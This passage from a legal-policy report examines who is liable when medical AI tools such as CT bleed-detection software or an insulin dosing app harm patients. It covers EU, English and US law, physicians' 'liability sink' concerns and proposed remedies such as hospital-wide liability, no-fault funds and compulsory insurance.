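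The fourth presumption is the most useful in AI cases, and it can also apply to the causal link. The patient doesn't have to explain how the model works or why its workings make his case hard to prove. But he still has to show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer disclosed that the device misses one in ten bleeds, so a single missed bleed won't be enough. If other hospitals had reported 30 similar misses, he would have a much stronger case.

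The second presumption will become more important in August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply to medical devices. For example, a manufacturer whose software lacks legally required logs would face a presumption of defect. Until then, patients have to rely mainly on the MDR and other safety rules already in force.

If a defect and the radiologist's mistake both caused the disability, her mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. Suppose his damages are €2 million and a court considers the radiologist 70% responsible. He can still collect the full €2 million from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover €1.4 million from the hospital or the radiologist under national law. This is a significant change from treating the human check as a defence. The manufacturer also can't limit its liability to him by contract, so a licence like the one in *Sampson*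 would not protect it from a product liability claim.

The manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. It would struggle to use this defence for thin bleeds, because it had measured the problem itself. It also cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after sale if a software update within its control caused it. The patient has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. His right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on sale.

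The Directive applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, such as importers, but not to a hospital that only uses the software. A hospital that substantially modifies the software and puts it back into service can become liable as its manufacturer. A hospital that builds software for its own use might also be liable as a manufacturer, even though such software is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties.

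### Suing the clinician in Europe, and late national laws

A European patient who sues the radiologist or hospital instead gets none of the Directive's help with evidence and proof, and must rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made evidence easier to obtain and, in some cases, presumed a causal link between someone's fault and the AI's output, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

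All 27 member states must have national laws implementing the product liability Directive in place by 9 December 2026. By the summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Another twelve had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

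In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private manufacturer. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive where they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state for the delay, but neither is much help to someone who needs to pay for care now.

National laws will also differ. Manufacturers in Finland will not be able to use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the fourth presumption easier to obtain there. Courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this, because it generally prohibits states from setting stricter or more lenient rules.

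### England and Wales

The UK's rules on defective products don't follow the new Directive. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on liability for AI harms under the law of England and Wales. Its main conclusion is that existing law can resolve most disputes about AI. The statement is not law, but judges have adopted some of the taskforce's earlier statements. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

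Under the *Bolam* test, the radiologist is not negligent if a responsible body of radiologists would have acted as she did, provided that their view withstands logical analysis, a condition added in *Bolitho*. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that, when the taskforce's statement applies this test to AI, a professional risks a finding of negligence if she doesn't understand her tool well enough or doesn't properly oversee its output. She may also be negligent for not using AI. The statement gives the example of a radiologist who refuses, without a logical reason, to use a system that is effective at finding tumours.

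A clinician could not defend herself by saying that she had examined only the areas the software marked. In *KJY v University College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust*, a case about a hip abnormality in X-rays taken for another reason, the court rejected any suggestion that part of the image could go unreviewed. CMS's *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging* quotes the judgment. The same reasoning should apply to a CT scan on which the software flagged nothing.

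A patient who sues an NHS hospital will probably find the case simpler than in the US. An NHS trust is liable for its employees' negligence. It also owes patients a duty of care that it can't delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the software was defective. A trust that pays compensation can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, under their contract or under a 1978 law on sharing liability.

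Liability is harder to establish when nobody at the hospital was careless. Suppose the radiologist had searched for six minutes, as the instructions required, and had still missed a bleed that most of her colleagues would miss too. Clyde & Co points out that a defendant would then argue that the claim fails because there was no breach of duty. In the EU, the patient could bring a product liability claim instead. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it probably doesn't cover software supplied on its own. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* reports that Medical Protection, which defends doctors, calls this a gap in the law.

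A patient may be able to claim under the Act if the manufacturer builds the bleed-detection model into a CT scanner, but probably can't if it sells the same model as separate software. The patient could still sue the manufacturer in negligence, but would have to prove that it was careless. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, plans to review whether the Act should cover software. In July, Clyde & Co expected a public consultation later in the year.

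A patient who claims that a radiologist should have used AI has to show what would probably have happened if the radiologist had used it. This is harder if the manufacturer has since updated the software, because running the current version on the old scan doesn't prove that the earlier version would have flagged a bleed. The earlier version can be tested only if someone kept a copy.

### When the patient acted alone

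Suppose the insulin app reads a 60-gram meal as 80 grams and suggests 10 units instead of 8. The user injects them, passes out and suffers a brain injury. No clinician checked the suggestion, so the manufacturer is the main defendant. A clinic could also be liable if it had entered the wrong settings, but not merely because its patient used an app.

In the EU, the new Directive would help her claim. A court would consider the needs of the lay people the company intended the app for, and foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Unlike the radiologist's mistake in the CT case, her own fault can reduce or eliminate her compensation. But she could hardly have noticed an error of 20 grams, so a court should have little reason to blame her for missing it.

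The manufacturer would have a better argument for blaming the user if the app had read 160 grams of carbohydrate and suggested 18 units of insulin to someone who normally injects between 6 and 10. Even then, a court might ask why the app suggested such a dose. If the company could have added a personal dose limit, it would look bad blaming the user for missing an error that this simple check would have caught.

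The case of the father who doses his child using the adult profile is different because the child is the injured person. The Directive allows compensation to be reduced only for the fault of the injured person or someone for whom that person is responsible, and a child isn't responsible for his father. If the app was defective because it didn't show whose profile was active, the Directive's wording suggests that the father's mistake would not reduce the child's compensation. The manufacturer might be able to recover part of it from the father under national law.

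In the US, the learned intermediary rule would probably not help the manufacturer if a patient downloaded its app without a prescription, because there was no physician to warn. If her doctor prescribed the app and entered the settings, the manufacturer could argue that it only had to warn him. Most states reduce damages by the patient's share of fault. If a jury awarded $1 million and found her 20% at fault, she would receive $800,000. In some states she would receive nothing if she was at least half at fault.

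In England, she would probably have to prove negligence because the app is software without a physical product. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the taskforce considers people who use AI for non-commercial purposes less likely than businesses to share the blame for their own injury.

If she had asked a general chatbot for the dose instead, its developer might still be liable, even though the chatbot isn't a medical device. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that, under the taskforce's statement, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms. That gives the developer little protection here, because people already ask chatbots about their medicines, and questions about insulin are easy to foresee. In the EU, the chatbot counts as a product under the new Directive because it is software. The developer would probably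 argue that "inject 10 units" is only information, which is a stronger argument for a chatbot's answer than for a flag on a scan.

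## Who should answer: the dispute over shifting liability

The radiologist is the obvious person for a patient to sue over a missed bleed. Her name is on the report, and the patient does not need to understand how the software works to argue that she should have looked longer. Many doctors think this is unfair because it makes clinicians answer for faults they could not control.

### The crumple zone and the sink

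In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the operators thought it was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light showed only whether the valve was getting the signal to open. Many people blamed the operators, although the panel had misled them much as a missing flag can mislead a radiologist.

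In 2024 Tom Lawton, an intensive care doctor in Bradford, and colleagues from law, philosophy and computer science applied a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They warned that the usual arrangement, in which the AI recommends and the clinician decides, may reduce the clinician's role to checking that the recommendation makes sense, while leaving her legally accountable for the result.

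Their argument depends on four premises, which a court or hospital could check for a particular device:

1. The clinician could not reasonably have caught the error.
2. She takes the blame or pays for it anyway.
3. Someone else could have prevented it more easily.
4. That party has less reason to prevent it because she takes the blame.

Clinicians' ability to catch an AI error varies a great deal. In Chanda's dermatology experiment, physicians kept a right answer about two times in three when the AI was wrong, so clinicians can catch many wrong outputs. A fair test of whether to blame a clinician is how many of her peers catch the same error in the same conditions. A radiologist who overlooks a bleed that the software missed can't easily blame the software if nine in ten radiologists find it, but it makes little sense to blame her if only two in ten do. That share may fall as clinicians get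 out of practice. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians were concerned about losing skills, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

Clinicians seldom pay damages themselves. An NHS trust pays for its employees' negligence, and a US physician's insurer normally pays for hers. But a clinician may still face a disciplinary investigation, and a malpractice payment made on a US physician's behalf goes into a federal database that hospitals check before letting her practise. The mock jurors in Bernstein's experiment were, if anything, slightly more lenient towards the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed. However, only the radiologist was on trial, so the experiment can't show how jurors would divide blame between her and the AI's manufacturer.

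We can often identify someone who could have prevented the error with less effort. The CT manufacturer had measured its software's weakness on thin bleeds, and one change to the screen would reach every radiologist who uses the software.

There is much less evidence that manufacturers are less careful when clinicians take the blame. This is plausible, particularly where a licence that leaves the final decision to doctors helps the developer escape a claim, as in the Alabama heart-screening case. But manufacturers also have to satisfy regulators and customers, and an injured patient may still sue them.

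### What American doctors are asking for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a liability framework in October 2026 that it described as a call for clear accountability. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reported that the framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. The AMA reasons that much of how AI is built and deployed is outside physicians' control. It wants to hold accountable whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, according to Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*.

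The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If a court orders the CT manufacturer to pay a patient $2 million, but the hospital has agreed to indemnify the manufacturer against claims arising from use of the software, the hospital has to repay the manufacturer. Such clauses can undo almost any reform that makes developers liable, so lawmakers who want developers to bear the cost would have to restrict them too. The EU's new Directive stops a manufacturer from limiting what it owes the patient, but it doesn't obviously stop the manufacturer from recovering the money from a hospital under their contract.

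Some clinicians object to vendors' terms even when no one has been harmed. The KevinMD opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) argues that vendors' blanket disclaimers were tolerable for scheduling software but not for software that writes a suicide risk assessment. It urges investors to ask companies how they divide liability with the clinician.

In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful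 errors.

The rule on required use is the most persuasive part, because a radiologist who can't refuse the software, choose its cut-off or see its test results has very little control over it. The Greater Louisville Medical Society raised a similar concern in *Protecting Physicians from Proprietary Clinical Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026), a resolution submitted to Kentucky's state medical association. The resolution notes that insurers and software vendors are increasingly deploying clinical AI.

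Whether the wider shield protects doctors depends on what "as intended" means. If the instructions are vague, such as "verify all results", every missed bleed looks like a breach, so the shield would protect nobody. Doctors who want this protection therefore need specific instructions, even though these add to their duties.

One panellist at an AMA event put less emphasis on protection, saying physicians should understand that they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes, according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. The same speaker wanted to make developers disclose what their tools can and can't do. The two demands fit together, since a doctor can hardly answer for her use of a tool whose limits the developer has hidden.

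### Hospitals, developers and the FDA

Hospitals and doctors mostly agree that developers should be accountable for their AI devices. In comments on the FDA's discussion paper about generative AI, provider groups argued that technology companies should be responsible for their devices' safety and performance because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Bettelheim adds that hospitals generally also want developers and vendors to monitor performance, since flaws in a "black box" can be hard for a hospital to find.

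This argument is strong when applied to the model but weaker when applied to how people use it. A hospital can re-read 150 scans a month without knowing how the CT software works internally, and the manufacturer would need the hospital's scans to do the same.

The device makers' trade association, AdvaMed, wants the FDA to keep its current approaches. It opposes post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. The AMA has also called for risk-based oversight, so the two groups agree on the principle but will probably disagree about which products are risky.

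The FDA can't give the provider groups everything they want, because it decides which devices may be sold, while state courts decide who pays damages. Stricter review could hurt these groups, because premarket approval can pre-empt state-law claims against the manufacturer, which would leave the hospital and the clinician as the main defendants. Provider groups that ask for stricter review should also ask Congress to allow those claims.

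For now, hospitals expect to be the ones who pay. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference that health systems and leading AI companies were in a "standoff" over who would control AI agents and be responsible for them. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are finding companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. The law may be heading that way, but the Alabama case shows that a medical software developer can still avoid a claim.

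### The British version of the argument

The Medical Protection Society wants UK law to treat AI tools as products, so that a patient could claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The Society has a financial interest in this change because it helps doctors meet the cost of claims, but it is right to object to the gap in the law for standalone software.

The MHRA's national commission on AI in healthcare recognised the liability sink in its September 2026 report but, according to the Society, made no specific recommendation on product liability law. That leaves the question largely to the Law Commission's planned review.

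Treating the CT software as a product would help patients who can blame a misleading screen more than those whose bleed was one of the expected misses the manufacturer had disclosed. It would give patients another defendant and might give the NHS trust a better chance of recovering part of what it paid, but the radiologist could still be sued for negligence.

### Six ways to move the cost

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi developed a common principle in law and economics, that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. The AMA's "best positioned" test is similar. With the CT software, who should bear the cost under this principle depends on the fault. The manufacturer can most easily fix a misleading screen, the hospital can most easily allow more than two minutes per scan, and only the radiologist can look at a marked spot before dismissing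 the flag.

| Remedy | Who gains a reason to prevent harm | Who bears the cost | Likely effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is liable | The developer | The developer, then hospitals through higher prices | Better screens, but perhaps more false flags |
| Each party pays according to its control over the risk | All of them, if they can predict their share | All of them, plus higher legal costs | More logging, since everyone needs evidence |
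| The hospital is liable for everyone | The hospital | The hospital and its insurer | More time and better checks |
| Clinicians who follow the instructions get a safe harbour | The clinician, but only to follow the instructions | The patient, if nobody else is liable | Careful box-ticking, unless the instructions are good |
| A no-fault fund pays | Hardly anyone, unless contributions rise with harm | Whoever pays the levy or tax | Clinicians may report mistakes more freely |
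| The AI company must carry insurance | The company, if its premium reflects its safety record | The company, then its customers | The insurer may demand tests and logs |

Developer liability could make the radiologist's work harder. Patients sue over missed bleeds far more readily than over false flags, so a manufacturer that pays for every miss has a reason to reduce its legal risk by lowering the cut-off. The radiologist would then have more flags to check. As with the update considered earlier, a larger share of them would be false, and she might dismiss more of the correct ones.

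**Sharing liability by control** is fairer in principle but slow and expensive to apply, because each defendant needs experts to show that the others had more control. Michelle Mello, who reviewed the US cases with Guha, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve such issues. But she warns, according to Medical Brief, that this takes time and that early inconsistencies raise costs for everyone who develops or adopts AI. If each defendant owes only its own share, the patient loses whatever a bankrupt developer can't pay.

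In the 1990s, Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed **hospital-wide liability**, under which US hospitals, instead of individual doctors, would be liable for malpractice in their care. This arrangement suits AI because the hospital buys the software, schedules the staff and keeps the logs. A large hospital can also negotiate indemnities with the manufacturer, which a radiologist can't. A small clinic has much less bargaining power and might stop using AI.

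Under **no-fault compensation**, the patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless. New Zealand pays for many treatment injuries this way and bars most lawsuits for compensation in return. A country could fund a similar scheme for AI devices with a levy on each scan. Someone would still have to decide whether earlier treatment would have prevented the patient's disability, which may be the hardest question in the case. A flat levy also costs a careful manufacturer as much as a careless one, so the fund should charge more for devices that cause more harm.

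Compulsory insurance keeps money available for compensation if a small company fails. It works best when the company is clearly liable. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, and the state was considering shared liability, according to Tanner. Anderson sees the policy as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some liability for more autonomous products.

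Under the plan announced in January 2026, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI renewed prescriptions on its own. Even if none of the 250 contained an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, so an insurer would need to keep monitoring the results before it could set a sensible premium. When no doctor reviews a renewal, Doctronic can't easily argue that a doctor made the final decision. The CT manufacturer can argue this, so a policy of the same size might rarely pay out for a missed bleed. The insulin app's maker is closer to Doctronic's position, because no clinician checks the dose.

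Many physicians don't want AI to take that role at all. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) calls for model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. Doctors are easiest to excuse when the AI acts without them, but if they insist on making the final decision, they have to accept some responsibility for it.

### Less care, less innovation or no defendant

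Critics of a liability shield worry that clinicians who can't be sued will stop checking. The best evidence comes from US military hospitals, where active-duty personnel could not sue for malpractice but their family members could in many cases. Frakes and Gruber (2019) found that this immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5% with no measurable harm to patients. The study did not involve AI, and the doctors could still face discipline. It suggests that fear of lawsuits may contribute less to careful medicine than lawyers assume. A shield that requires the radiologist to search the scan first should be safer still, if someone checks the logs.

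Developers can object that liability slows innovation, and some evidence supports this. Galasso and Luo found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after lawsuits raised the risk for companies that supplied the plastics, partly because suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers. A company that supplies a general AI model to many industries might likewise refuse to sell it for medical devices, which would be a tiny part of its business but a large part of its legal risk.

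But protecting doctors can also reduce innovation. In another study, Galasso and Luo found less patenting of medical devices in states that had limited healthcare providers' liability, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. According to the AMA, liability is a top concern for physicians and makes them hesitate to adopt AI, so some may not use it at all. A law that settles who pays could therefore increase the use of AI even if developers pay more than they do now.

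The objection that injured patients could go uncompensated is harder to answer. Suppose a safe harbour protects the radiologist, premarket approval blocks the claim against the manufacturer and the hospital did nothing careless. The patient gets nothing, although he might have won against the radiologist without the safe harbour. Compulsory insurance wouldn't help, because an insurer pays only if the company it covers is liable. Lawmakers should therefore protect clinicians only when the patient can claim against someone else or be paid from a fund.

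### The same missed bleed under two rules

The radiologist spent 90 seconds reviewing the unflagged scan of the patient with the thin bleed. The hospital allows two minutes per scan, but the instructions call for six. The patient's damages are $2 million.

A safe harbour for clinicians who follow the instructions would probably not protect this radiologist, because she couldn't have searched every slice properly in 90 seconds. She would be liable much as she is now, even though the hospital's rota made it almost impossible for her to comply. If she had recorded her own finding and spent the full six minutes, she would be protected, but she would probably have had a good defence anyway. The safe harbour would mainly save her from a long lawsuit. It would change the outcome more often if the instructions asked for less than a competent radiologist normally does, but it would then protect poor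 care.

Under hospital-wide liability, the patient would sue only the hospital. He would still have to prove that someone there was careless, but he wouldn't have to show whether it was the radiologist who rushed or the manager who wrote the rota. The hospital could then try to recover part of the $2 million from the manufacturer if the screen was misleading.

This gives the hospital a reason to change the rota, though perhaps not a strong enough one. Suppose it reads 12,000 head scans a year. Spending four more minutes on each would take 800 hours and cost $160,000 at $200 an hour. About 1,200 of the scans contain a bleed, and the software fails to flag 120 of them. If the extra time means radiologists catch 60% of the unflagged bleeds instead of 38%, they will find about 26 more a year.

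| Missed bleeds that lead to a $2 million payment | Payments avoided each year | Cost of the extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | About $264,000 | $160,000 |
| 1 in 400 | About $132,000 | $160,000 |

If only one in 400 missed bleeds led to a claim, the hospital would save money by keeping the two-minute slots and paying the claims. That rate is plausible because many missed bleeds cause no lasting harm and most injured patients never sue. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed 1984 hospital records from New York, found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. If the risk of lawsuits doesn't persuade hospitals to pay for the extra four minutes, a regulator or accreditation body would have to require the longer slots.
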